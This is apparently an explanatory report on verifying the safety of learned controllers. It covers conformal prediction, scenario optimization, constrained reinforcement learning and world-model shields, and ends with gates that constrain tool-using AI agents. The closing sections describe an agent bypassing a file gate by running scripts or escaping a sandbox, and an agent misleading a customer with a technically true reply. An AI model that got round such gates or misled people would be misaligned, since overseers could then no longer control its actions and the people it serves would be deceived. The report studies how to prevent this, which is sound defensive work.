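Language models can now write the dynamics model as computer code. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes how a language model writes a simulator once, and the program then computes each next state. People and software can inspect and verify such a program. Unlike VELM's formulas, it can contain "if" statements, so it can represent locked wheels or a collision exactly. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) argues that if a program reproduces the dynamics exactly, errors can come only from the specification or perception.

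The difficulty is to establish that the program really is exact. Developers commonly compare it with recorded runs and accept it if every step matches. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, studied what such a test can miss. If an event occurs in a fraction r of runs, the probability that N independent runs all miss it is

(1 − r)ᴺ

One experiment used a cart that could hit a wall. In the hardest setting, random driving reached the wall in 0.24% of runs. At that rate, a test of 100 runs would miss the wall 79% of the time, and a test of 1,000 runs would miss it 9% of the time. If no run in the test reaches the wall, a program that leaves the wall out passes perfectly.

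A planner that relied on the faulty program drove the cart into the wall in every episode and stayed there. There was a large reward beyond the wall and a smaller one on the other side. A planner with the correct model went to collect the smaller one. Random driving almost never reached the wall, but the planner with the faulty program headed straight for it because the program's mistake made the reward look best there. Aguilar Martín found that only about 2% of the states and actions the planner ran the program on were in the region where the test could reliably detect the error.

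When the recorded runs did include collisions, OpenAI's GPT-5.x models usually repaired the program. On the cart and a similar pendulum task, they wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. In 156 other attempts, they never recovered a rule about a region of a plane, such as a disc in which a moving object stops, although a simple curve-fitting method could locate the disc from some of the same data. When Aguilar Martín told the model the region's shape and location, it inferred the remaining constant every time. Newer models may do better, but no model can infer a rule from data that the rule did not affect.

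Smoothness makes this kind of error easier to find. If two smooth models disagree strongly at one point, they must also disagree nearby, so a test can detect the difference anywhere in that region. Suppose their predictions differ by 1 at some point, the test tolerates a difference of 0.1, and neither prediction changes faster than its input. The predictions then differ by more than the tolerance at every point less than 0.45 away. "If" statements let programs describe collisions exactly, but they also allow errors confined to arbitrarily small regions, which tests can miss.

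These experiments tested planners rather than shields, but a shield would have the same weakness. If a language model wrote a program to model the car from a hundred short drives, it might leave out that brakes weaken when they overheat, and a proof based on that program would not hold on a long descent.

The companion paper, *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), includes a deliberately faulty program for inferring hidden information in a game. The program passed its test with no mismatches in 8,156 comparisons, yet a player relying on it lost every game. The paper recommends testing such programs on the situations the planner considers. It also found that adding the missing rule to the written description worked better than showing the language model more examples. For the car, an engineer would have to know that brakes overheat and include that in the description.

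## What can be guaranteed from samples?

An engineer who has no equations for the car can still drive it many times and count the crashes. A policy that crashes on 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of finishing 300 independent runs safely. So after 300 runs without a crash, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the crash rate is at most 1%. In general, after n runs without a crash, the engineer can say with the same confidence that the crash rate is at most about 3/n.

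Bounding the crash rate at one in a million therefore takes about three million crash-free runs. At half an hour each, that is 171 years of driving for one car, or two months for a fleet of 1,000. A single crash in those runs raises the bound to about 1.6 in a million, and any change to the policy means starting the runs again.

This calculation does not depend on the dynamics, the size of the neural network or the number of state variables. A drone with twelve variables needs the same number of runs as the car with two, whereas a grid for the drone would need 10²⁰ times as many points as a grid for the car.

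### Conformal prediction

Testing shows how often the whole system fails, but a shield or planner also needs to know how far its predictions can be off. Conformal prediction turns recorded errors into such a bound. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, survey its uses in control and rely on a version called split conformal prediction. The engineer trains a predictor on one part of the data and tries it on K other runs, the calibration runs. Each of these gets a score, such as how many metres further the car travelled than predicted. The bound C is the p-th smallest score, where

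p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

and δ is the tolerated chance of error. The score of the next run is then at most C with probability at least 1 − δ. With 99 calibration runs and δ = 5%, p is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 1.8 metres and the model predicts that the car will stop in 40 metres, the car should allow 41.8.

The new run comes from the same source as the 99 calibration runs, so its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it takes one of the first 95 is at least 95%. The predictor can be any neural network, because a bad one only makes C larger.

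If p is greater than K, even the largest recorded score isn't enough and the bound is infinite. A finite bound needs K ≥ (1 − δ)/δ, which means at least 19 runs for an error probability δ of 5%, 999 for 0.1% and 999,999 for one in a million.

This method can use far fewer runs than three million tests, but its guarantee is weaker, because the probability is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. With 999 runs and δ = 0.1%, C is the largest error so far, and on average one new run in 1,000 exceeds it. With 95% confidence, the engineer can only say that at most three in 1,000 do, which is the same 3/n bound that plain testing gives. Lindemann and colleagues describe a correction that provides this kind of confidence. With 1,000 runs and δ = 5%, it sets C to the 990th smallest score instead of the 951st.

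The probability is also an average over conditions. If one drive in 25 is on ice, a bound with a 5% error rate can fail on every icy drive and still be valid. Lindemann and colleagues note that nobody can guarantee coverage for each condition without further assumptions, such as a finite list of conditions. An engineer can divide each score by the prediction's estimated uncertainty, which makes the bound wider when the road is icy, but the guarantee still holds only on average.

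### Errors over a whole run

A crash at any step ruins the whole run, so the error bounds have to hold at every step. The simplest way to ensure this is a union bound. In a 50-step run, the chance that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of the 50 individual chances of failure. To keep that sum within 5%, the engineer can allow only a 0.1% chance of failure per step, which requires at least 999 calibration runs. With exactly 999, the bound at each step is the largest error recorded at that step. A 500-step run would need 9,999 calibration runs for the same 5% limit.

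Adding up the chances is wasteful because errors cluster. If a prediction is far off at step 30, it is usually far off at step 31 too, and the sum counts the same bad run twice. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, give each run a single score instead:

R = max(w₁R₁, w₂R₂, …, w_T·R_T)

Here R₁ to R_T are the errors at each step and w₁ to w_T are weights. If C bounds R, the error at step t is at most C/w_t, for all steps at once. Getting an error rate of 5% now takes only 19 calibration runs, however long the run is, plus some data for choosing the weights.

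Predictions usually get worse with time, so if all weights were equal, the large errors at the last step would also set the bound for the first step. Cleaveland and colleagues use optimization to choose the weights that make C smallest. They use a separate part of the data for this, because weights fitted to the calibration runs would make the weighted errors smaller on those runs than on a new one.

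They aimed for 95% coverage in two simulations. For pedestrians' paths predicted 20 steps (2.5 seconds) ahead, the union bound held on 99.5% of runs and the single score on 95.6%. For the altitude of an F-16 fighter jet over 25 steps, the figures were 99.3% and 95.3%. The union bound's extra coverage comes from larger regions that a planner must keep clear of, so it isn't a benefit here. The single score shrank these regions more in the pedestrian simulation, where the prediction errors included more extreme cases.

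### Conformal reachability

If an engineer knows a limit on the noise, a reachability check of a learned model can give a plain yes or no, as Gupta, in *Safety Verification of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, proposes. Ma and colleagues assume no such limit and estimate the errors with conformal prediction. Their method, ReCORS, checks a finished policy in four steps:

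1. A neural network learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. Applied repeatedly, it predicts the whole path that the policy will take from a given starting state.
2. The policy runs 1,000 times, and conformal prediction bounds the distance between the predicted and the true state at each step. All the bounds together may fail on 10% of runs.
3. For a new starting state, the verifier surrounds each predicted state with its error bound and checks whether any of these sets touches a forbidden state. If the model predicts that the car will stop 6 metres from the wall and the error bound is 4 metres, this starting state passes.
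4. The verifier repeats the check for 2,000 random starting states and records the fraction F that pass.

The final guarantee combines these numbers:

Pr[safe for K steps] ≥ (F − √(ln(2/β)/(2N))) · (1 − δ) · (1 − β)

N is the number of starting states, δ is the error rate of the conformal bounds, and β is the chance that the starting states are unrepresentative. The square root allows for chance in sampling them. Ma and colleagues use N = 2,000, δ = 10% and β = 5%. If every starting state passes, the guarantee is 0.97 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 83%. No policy could get a better guarantee in these experiments, even one that never crashes.

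Stricter settings would raise this ceiling but require more data. A guarantee of 99.9% could allow about 0.03% for each of the three sources of error, which would require about 49 million starting states under the formula. The formula's square root makes it very cautious when every state passes. In that case, only about 27,000 states would be required under the reasoning behind the 3/n rule.

The theorem also wrongly assumes that the conformal guarantee holds at every starting state, when conformal prediction provides it only on average over starting states. The error matters little, because adding the three failure probabilities, instead of multiplying the success probabilities, requires only the average guarantee and lowers the ceiling from 83% to 82%.

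#### Training the model and the policy together

Ordinary policies tend to fail this check after a few steps, so Ma and colleagues train policies to pass it. In every round, they collect runs with the current policy and refit the dynamics model, giving extra weight to the variables that matter most for the safety rules. They then adjust the policy to earn more reward and to reduce the worst violation within the error bounds. The horizon starts short and grows during training. Conformal prediction sorts scores, which gives no useful derivatives, so a second neural network estimates the error bounds during training. The final check uses properly calibrated bounds.

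The safety gradients pass through the learned model, not the environment, so the environment can be random, contain jumps or provide no derivatives. Only the learned model has to be differentiable, which it is as a neural network.

Jumps in the dynamics still cause trouble because they produce large prediction errors. Suppose the car's wheels sometimes lock and it slides much further than the smooth model predicts. If this happens on 2% of runs, the bounds don't have to cover the slides, because they are allowed to fail on 10% of runs. If it happens on 15%, the bounds must be wide enough to cover many of the slides, and the car has to leave that much room on every run.

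#### Results in seven settings

Ma and colleagues compared ReCORS with five safe reinforcement learning algorithms that have no formal guarantee: PPO-Lagrangian, PCPO, CRPO, P3O and RESPO. They applied the same check to the policies from all six.

| Setting | Variables | Safety rule | ReCORS against the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 4 | Pole within 0.2 radians of upright, cart within 2.4 m of the centre | High guaranteed probability for at least 50 steps, while the others had no useful guarantee beyond 20 |
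| Lane following | 3 | Within 0.7 m of the lane's centre, heading within 45 degrees | Stronger guarantee |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | Limits on position and tilt, no collisions | Highest reward; RESPO and CRPO had similar horizons but barely moved |
| Full quadrotor | 12 | Limits on position and tilt, no collisions | Much higher reward than RESPO and CRPO, which again barely moved |
| Planar quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | At least 0.5 m from the nearest obstacle | Stronger guarantee than all but RESPO, which barely moved |
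| CarGoal, a car among hazards | 72 sensor readings | Avoid hazards and fragile objects | Stronger guarantee |
| HalfCheetah, a running robot | 17 sensor readings | Speed limit | Stronger guarantee, but less reward than CRPO and PPO-Lagrangian |

A drone that stays in place is easy to verify, so a long verified horizon means little unless the policy also earns a reasonable reward. ReCORS was the only method that achieved both. Its policies also had few violations in tests that lasted far longer than the verified horizon.

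Surprisingly, the single score for whole runs rarely beat the union bound here, and on the planar quadrotor it did worse. Ma and colleagues explain that their trained systems had similar errors at every step, which left little for the weights to improve.

CarGoal has six times as many variables as the full quadrotor, the largest system in this report so far with a hard guarantee on a reinforcement learning policy. But the horizons are still short, since 50 cartpole steps last 2.5 seconds. A guarantee of 83% also allows about one run in six to fail. It covers only the finished policy, not training, which begins with random actions and breaks the safety rules many times. The method also assumes that the agent observes the state perfectly.

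### Scenario optimization

Conformal prediction measures the errors of an existing predictor, while scenario optimization uses one set of samples both to design something and to certify it. Suppose an engineer wants a rule of the form "stay at least c·v² from the wall" and picks the smallest c that would have prevented a crash in all N test stops. With 95% confidence, the probability that this rule fails to prevent a crash in a new stop is at most about 3/N.

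The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes how the scenario approach produces certificates for unknown dynamics. A barrier function must satisfy its conditions at every state, and these conditions depend on the dynamics. The scenario approach imposes the conditions only at sampled states and uses the observed next state in place of the equations. The resulting certificate comes with an upper bound on the probability that a new sample violates the conditions, and a confidence level for that bound.

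The engineer needs more samples when the formula has more coefficients to choose, because such a formula can fit the samples more closely without being right elsewhere. A polynomial of degree four has 15 coefficients for two state variables and 1,820 for twelve. To limit violations to 1% with 95% confidence, the engineer needs about 2,200 samples for two variables and 190,000 for twelve.

The theory that Wu and colleagues use for their black-box invariant sets also requires conditions that are convex in the coefficients. Polynomials with unknown coefficients can meet this requirement, but neural networks generally don't. Lindemann and colleagues mention a recent extension to non-convex problems. Conformal prediction needs a second set of data, but it needs neither convexity nor a count of coefficients, because the engineer fixes the score before looking at the calibration data.

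#### What does a 0.1% violation mean?

As with the black-box invariant sets, the few states where a certificate fails may be the ones nearest the wall, such as the last 10 centimetres (0.1%) of a 100-metre road. A policy may also visit these states far more often than random sampling does.

*PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) applies scenario optimization to single steps, but such guarantees weaken with every further step. Sampling whole runs avoids this problem. *A Barrier-Based Scenario Approach to Verify Safety-Critical Systems* (2022) draws random starting conditions and parameters, and proves that the probability of violating its certificate corresponds to the probability of drawing an unsafe run.

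*Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (2021) relates the sampled problem to the original one, which has infinitely many conditions, and derives a lower bound on the probability that the system is safe. Covering the gaps between samples generally requires a limit on how fast the conditions can change from one state to the next. The samples must also be close together, so the number needed can again grow exponentially with the number of variables.

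### When the policy changes

All these guarantees assume that new runs resemble the sampled ones. The agent can break this assumption by changing its own behaviour. Suppose pedestrians stayed within 1.2 metres of their predicted paths on 95% of sampled drives, and a car uses this distance to plan a faster route past them. Pedestrians react differently to the faster car, so the 1.2-metre bound no longer applies. New data would give a new distance, but using it would change the plan and, in turn, how pedestrians react.

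Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, break this circle by adding a margin before the new policy runs:

new distance = measured distance + β × largest change in the car's actions

Here β limits how much a pedestrian's path can change for a given change in the car's actions. If β is 0.5 metres for each m/s² and the new plan changes the acceleration by at most 0.4 m/s², the car must allow 1.4 metres. It then drives with the new plan, collects data and calibrates again. The first plan must already be safe, for instance because it allows a generous 2 metres. The guarantees held in simulations of a car with a pedestrian and of a quadcopter.

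The number β exists only if the motion of both the car and the pedestrian is Lipschitz continuous. Using a learned model had removed the need to assume that the real environment is smooth, but that assumption is needed again when the policy changes. The assumption doesn't suit a pedestrian who either steps off the kerb or waits. The margin can also become very large over long horizons, for the same reason that a verifier's bounds do.

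*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds a similar margin for controllers based on barrier functions. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) start from a policy known to be safe and use its data to decide how far a new policy may depart from it without exceeding a chosen risk.

Another option is to recalibrate after every update. This requires a new set of runs each time, and the new policy has no guarantee during those runs.

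### When the environment changes

If the mix of conditions is all that changes, an engineer can reweight the data. Suppose 10% of the calibration drives were on wet roads, but half of the drives this coming winter will be. Each wet drive should then count five times as much as before, and each dry one a little over half as much. This works as long as wet roads behave as they did before. The engineer also has to know the ratios, and *Conformal Policy Control* notes that they are hard to evaluate when many variables describe the conditions.

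Without the ratios, the engineer can assume that the new distribution lies within a certain distance of the old one and choose a more cautious bound. Lindemann and colleagues tried this on the simulated F-16, with a target of 80% coverage. They shifted the averages of two starting conditions by a fifth of a standard deviation each, a change barely noticeable in any single flight. In the more precise of their two methods, coverage fell below 80% with the ordinary bound but exceeded 80% with the corrected one.

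They measured the change by total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. The distance was about 0.13. The correction adds this number to the target, so the bound has to cover 93% of the calibration runs instead of 80%. With a target of 99%, it would have to cover 112%, so the bound becomes infinite. If the guarantee tolerates only a 1% failure rate, the bound is finite only for changes smaller than 0.01. The correction is therefore least useful for safety-critical systems, which need low failure rates.

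Adaptive conformal prediction assumes nothing about how the data change. It widens the bound after every miss and narrows it slightly after every success, so the share of misses approaches the target in the long run. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) use this in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* to adjust when a learned shield takes over from the policy. Because the bound widens only after a miss, the method suits errors that do no damage, such as a misjudged distance on an empty road, but not errors that cause a crash.

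### Adversaries

An adversary can choose the conditions instead of drawing them at random. Suppose a policy crashes only when a reflection hits its camera at a particular angle, which happens on one drive in ten million. Three million test drives would probably show no crash, and the bound of one crash in a million drives would be correct. But someone who discovers the angle and brings a mirror can cause a crash on every drive.

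Adversarially robust conformal prediction covers some attacks. If an attacker can change a measurement by at most ρ, and each unit of change raises the score by at most L, then adding L·ρ to the bound restores the guarantee. For example, if an attacker can shift the measured distance to the wall by up to 2 metres, the car has 2 metres less road to use. The engineer has to know ρ in advance and can't estimate it from samples collected without an attacker.

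## How safe are methods that offer no formal proof?

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up an open bag of sweets. Nobody has equations for how the bag folds and the sweets slide, and the robot sees only camera images. The forbidden states are also hard to write as a formula, although anyone can recognize a spill in an image. For tasks like this, engineers use methods that learn from examples what is dangerous. Some affect only training, while others also check actions at run time.

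### Limits on average cost

Constrained policy optimization (CPO) and Lagrangian methods both try to keep the expected cost of a run under a limit. A Lagrangian method turns the limit into a penalty. The policy maximizes reward minus λ times cost, and after each batch of runs the algorithm adjusts the weight λ. In its simplest form, the update is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

where C is the average cost of the batch, d the limit and η a step size. Suppose a crash costs 1, the limit is 0.01 crashes per trip and η is 100. If the car crashes on 5% of trips in the first batch, λ rises from 0 to 4, so each crash now cancels 4 points of reward. If the crash rate then falls to 0.5%, λ drops to 3.5. The penalty reacts only to crashes that have already happened, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy may violate its constraints while λ is still adapting.

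CPO limits each training update instead. The textbook gives this simplified form:

maximize g·Δθ subject to C + b·Δθ ≤ d and ½ΔθᵀHΔθ ≤ δ

Here Δθ is the change to the policy's weights, and g and b predict how this change will affect reward and cost. The last condition keeps the new policy close to the old one, because the predictions are accurate only nearby. If the car crashes on 0.8% of trips and the limit is 1%, an update may raise the predicted crash rate by at most 0.2 percentage points. But the algorithm estimates C, g and b from a limited number of trips, so the true rate can rise by more than that.

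Both methods learn a policy and estimates of its future reward and cost. Neither checks actions at run time, and neither has a proof that the finished policy keeps even its average cost within the limit.

In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested the widely used PPO-Lagrangian method in the driving simulator MetaDrive, with a limit of 25 on average cost per episode. In the densest traffic, cost exceeded 25 in 39.2% of 500 test episodes and exceeded 100 in 31.6%. The average was therefore at least 33, so the policies missed the limit. Even a policy that met the limit could reach a cost of 100 in a quarter of its episodes, as long as the others had zero cost.

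Tightening the limit can reduce both reward and safety. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), PPO-Lagrangian did worse on both with a limit of 2 than with a limit of 25. Newer algorithms can do much better. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) reports violations in fewer than 0.5% of episodes for a simulated car and a simulated four-legged robot, with rewards close to the best competing results.

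A policy can also keep its costs low by doing very little. Tetteh and Fleming added a training reward from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description. In the densest traffic, the share of episodes with a cost above 100 fell from 31.6% to 19.4%, but the share with no cost and little reward rose from 5.2% to 28.6%. In the lightest traffic, the same change raised the share with a cost above 100 from 14% to 32.7%.

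### Safety critics

A safety critic is a network that estimates the chance that an action will lead to failure later. It learns from recorded steps by moving its estimate Q towards

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c)·γ·Q(s′, a′)

where c is 1 if the step is a failure and 0 otherwise, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is the discount factor. At run time, a shield blocks every action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. If all actions exceed it, the controller in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) takes the least risky one.

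*Learning to be Safe* (2020) introduced a critic of this kind, called SQRL, and reported substantially fewer failures during learning than earlier methods had. The paper derives a safety guarantee under standard assumptions. But in practice, nobody proves that the trained critic's estimates are right, and the paper leaves open how to handle states unlike those in the training data.

A critic also has to be trained on failures. If a car crashes on one trip in 10,000, even 100,000 recorded trips contain only about ten crashes, which may not cover every way to crash. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) describes a related failure on a cart-pole task. The agent's goal-seeking policy moved into states that its safety policy had rarely visited in training, and the safety policy failed when it took over there.

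The threshold can be hard to choose. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) tested SQRL on a simulated robot arm that had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. Without a shield, the arm toppled a block in 36% of 50 runs. A risk threshold of 10% reduced this to 28%. A threshold of 5% reduced it to 22%, but the arm failed to finish the task in 70% of runs.

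### Shields based on world models

A world model is a learned model that predicts the consequences of actions, often from camera images. An encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers called the latent state, and a second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. A shield can repeat this step to predict several steps ahead without equations for the dynamics.

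*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does this with a world model called DreamerV3. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, use a version in which another network estimates the probability of failure in each predicted state. The robot carries out the planned actions if the highest of these probabilities is below a threshold, and otherwise switches to a fallback plan. The model predictive shields for known dynamics also simulate the backup policy to check that it reaches a safe state, whereas this version assumes that the fallback is safe. Nobody has proved that the predictions are accurate.

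Latent-space shields use the value V from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the smallest safety margin under the best possible control. For the car, the margin was the distance to the wall, the next state came from equations, and software could compute V on a grid. Nakamura and colleagues replace each of these with a neural network. A classifier trained on images labelled safe or unsafe supplies the margin ℓ(z) for a latent state z, the world model predicts the next latent state z′, and reinforcement learning approximates

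V(z) = (1 − γ)·ℓ(z) + γ·min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, helps the learning converge. At run time, the shield predicts the latent state the proposed action would lead to. If V is high enough in that state, the action goes ahead. Otherwise a safety policy, which has learned to maximize V, takes over. In the block-lifting test, the shield reduced topplings to 20% of runs, and the arm completed the task in all the others.

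Nakamura and colleagues say that their implementation has no formal assurances, because all three networks can be wrong. To see how much this matters, they tested the method on a simulated car with three state variables, for which a grid gives an accurate solution. The image-based safety policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting states where safety was possible. A policy trained with the true state and equations avoided it from 246, so some of the ten failures probably came from learning V rather than using images.

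### Tests with and without a shield

Nakamura and colleagues also tested the shield on a real robot arm picking up an open bag of Skittles. The encoder turned 256 × 256 pixel images from two cameras into a latent state of 98,304 numbers. The training data were 1,300 recorded runs, including 150 demonstrations in which Skittles spilled. The shield guarded a deliberately poor policy that lifted the bag by its closed end.

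With a poorly trained policy and no shield, the robot spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often losing about 85% of the bag. With the shield, it spilled in four of 15, losing a single sweet in three of those runs and 24% of the bag in the fourth. The shield didn't hinder a well-trained policy, which had one spill in 15 runs with or without it. With only 15 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the poor policy's true spill rate with the shield is wide, from 8% to 55%.

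Two other papers report larger tests in simulation. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026), a planner had to steer a ball through a maze without letting it touch the walls or a block. The table shows the best shield from each test.

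| Task | Camera images | Runs per method | Failures without a shield | Failures with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a block between two others, simulated | Two, 128 × 128 pixels | 50 | 36% | 20% |
| Pulling a block from a stack, simulated | Two | 1,000 | 41% | 20% |
| Steering a ball through a maze, simulated | Two, 64 × 64 pixels | 150 | 48% | 7% |
| Lifting a bag of sweets, real robot | Two, 256 × 256 pixels | 15 | 73% | 27% |

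For the maze, the table shows the shield that let the ball reach the most goals. Another shield had fewer contacts but usually stopped the ball before it reached its goal.

### Overconfidence in unfamiliar states

A world model can make confident predictions about situations absent from its training data. In one of Seo and colleagues' examples, the training data contained no runs in which a car entered a certain forbidden area. When the world model predicted such a run, the predicted car jumped out of the area to a safe place. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action appear acceptable.

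Seo and colleagues therefore train several networks to predict the next latent state and treat strong disagreement between them as a failure to avoid. On the block-pulling task, the plain latent-space shield reduced failures from 41% to 30%, and this version reduced them to 20%, but it intervened 38% of the time instead of 7%. A version trained only on successful runs, which treated everything unfamiliar as dangerous, still failed in 28% of runs, so recognizing unfamiliar states did not replace training on examples of failure.

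However, networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car that entered a slippery area and moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks barely disagreed, so the shield didn't react in time and the car crashed. Huriot and colleagues' adaptive shield also failed, because it compared its value estimates with each other instead of with what the car was doing.

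Cao and Bansal's shield compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder infers from the next image. When recent predictions have been poor, it considers a wider range of possible states and uses the lowest V among them. They tested it on a real robot arm throwing a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed recorded throws, half of them failures, with four shields across 480 runs. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, about two-thirds of a second, their shield prevented twice as many failures as the best competing shield.

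Cao and Bansal's method needs at least one bad prediction before it can react, and they say it gives no formal safety guarantee. They do prove a bound on how often the prediction error exceeds the shield's allowance. With the settings used in the robot test, the bound is 45% of steps plus a term that shrinks over time, and it holds with a probability of at least 75%. Like other guarantees based on samples, the bound may no longer apply once the shield starts changing the robot's actions.

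### Hazards that the shield can't see

Kim and colleagues had a real robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The shield had to lift the pan before the wax got hotter than 72°C, but an ordinary camera doesn't show temperature. With only that camera, the safety policy left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of 20 runs. With an infrared camera as well, it lifted the pan every time.

It also lifted the pan in all 20 runs when the researchers used infrared images only in training, by having the world model learn to predict them from ordinary images. But the ordinary images didn't show the temperature, so the shield often acted earlier than necessary.

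In another test, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera images could show a spill but not, beforehand, whether the bottle was full. For more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill, the world model had put the risk below 20%. Statistical calibration made the shield more cautious, so that it allowed 14% of pours from a full bottle, but it also allowed only 18% of the harmless pours from an empty one. With a touch sensor on the gripper, the robot could pour from the empty bottle 60% of the time, and spills from the full one did not increase.

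Sometimes the camera shows a hazard but the encoder discards the information about it. A world model learns to predict its own next latent state, and may do this well without keeping all the information that matters for safety. Mootz and colleagues tested this in their maze with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. A shield using the world model's latent state classified the action the same way in both scenes of every pair. With a separate encoder trained only on safety labels, the shield classified the action correctly in both scenes in 86% of pairs.

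The separate encoder also made the shield more useful. With it, the ball reached 72% of its reachable goals, the same as with no shield, compared with 39% when the shield used the world model's latent state. A shield that can't locate the block has to reject many safe actions to avoid the dangerous ones.

### Is a large improvement worth more than a proof on a small system?

One view is that a large drop in failures on a hard task is worth more than a proof on a toy task. The Skittles experiment supports this. The learned shield made spills rarer and smaller, whereas a proof about a quadrotor doesn't help the robot, because nobody has an explicit model of the bag. The result on the three-variable car is also encouraging, since the learned shield came close to the accurate solution. But it is weaker evidence about the bag, which has no accurate solution to compare with.

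Others object that averages hide rare failures. Yun and colleagues argue that policies from constrained optimization may perform well in tests and still fail catastrophically in use. Ma and colleagues likewise describe the safety of such policies as empirical rather than guaranteed.

The maze experiment shows how an average can mislead. Mootz and colleagues calibrated each shield to accept about 2% of dangerous actions. The shield that used the world model's latent state accepted 1.8% overall, but it accepted 15.3% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block. The overall rate was low because most of the dangerous actions in the data involved walls, which the shield handled well.

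Small tests can also miss failures. Twenty successful runs in a row, as with the infrared camera, are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% at 95% confidence. In the PS2-RL comparison, a policy trained with a high penalty broke its safety rule on about one flight in a thousand. A test of 15 flights would miss a failure that rare 98.5% of the time.

The evidence supports using a learned shield when the alternative is no shield, but not using one instead of a proof where an adequate model exists. The missing proof also matters more when a failure would do more harm. Four spills in 15 runs may be acceptable with sweets, but not with boiling water.

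## Can verification reach open-ended domains?

An AI agent that handles someone's e-mail and runs code works in an open-ended domain, where nobody can list in advance everything that might happen. Such an agent is usually a language model that acts by calling tools, such as programs that send a message, write a file or make a payment.

Most of what the car's proof relied on is missing here. The car had two state variables, but this agent's environment includes every file on the computer, every website it reads and whatever its correspondents know and want. No equation gives a customer's next e-mail. Other actors also adapt to what the agent does. If a trading agent always buys at noon, other traders will learn to raise their prices just before, and the previous month's data will no longer describe the market. Harm is also harder to define, because "the customer was treated unfairly" is not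 an exact condition like "the car is inside the wall".

### What can an engineer prove about an e-mail agent?

Suppose the agent is allowed to write files in only one folder. The forbidden states are those in which it has changed a file anywhere else. A small program, the gate, receives each write request, works out which file it actually refers to, and refuses the request if that file is outside the folder. The proof is by induction, as it was for the car. At the start the agent has changed nothing outside the folder, and no step the gate permits changes this. The proof holds for any number of steps and any language model, and requires no derivatives.

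It still needs a model of the dynamics, but a very small one: writing to a file changes only that file. The agent must also be unable to bypass the gate. If it can run code, a script could write to the disk without calling the file tool, so the operating system or a sandbox must apply the same rule to scripts. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026), a design for financial agents, runs all agent-written code in a WebAssembly sandbox, where the code can reach only the memory and files it has permission to use. The proof then also depends on the code being unable to escape the sandbox.

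*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) works out which rules a gate can enforce if it must decide before each action takes effect. Ray's examples concern an assistant that sends e-mail and money. The table adds the folder rule and a rule against misleading people to these examples.

| Rule | What the gate needs to know | Can a gate enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes no file outside its folder | The true location of each file | Yes |
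| No recipient gets more than a set amount per day | A running total per recipient and a trusted clock | Yes |
| The agent sends nothing after the user revokes access | Whether the user has revoked access | Yes |
| Personal data go only to approved addresses | The address list, and whether a text contains personal data | Only as reliably as it can recognize personal data |
| A confirmation eventually follows every payment | What the agent will do later | No |
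| The agent misleads no one | What each reader knows and will believe | No known way |

The confirmation rule fails because a payment can't be undone. If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, but if the gate blocks it, it also stops agents that would have confirmed.

The last rule is difficult for a different reason. Suppose a customer asks whether a used car has ever been in an accident, and the agent replies that it passed its inspection last month. The reply is true, but it may leave the customer with a false belief. Proving that a reply won't mislead would require a model of the customer's mind and an exact line between a misleading answer and a short one. An engineer can prove something narrower, such as that every price in an e-mail comes from the company's database. That rules out invented prices but not the reply about the inspection.

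### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed guaranteed safe AI, a way to extend proofs to the world beyond the computer. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the model. The car's proof had the same three parts, but this proposal is meant for a larger scale, with highly capable AI systems and uses such as power grids, supply chains and DNA synthesis. A gatekeeper sits between the AI system and the world and passes on only the outputs that the verifier has approved.

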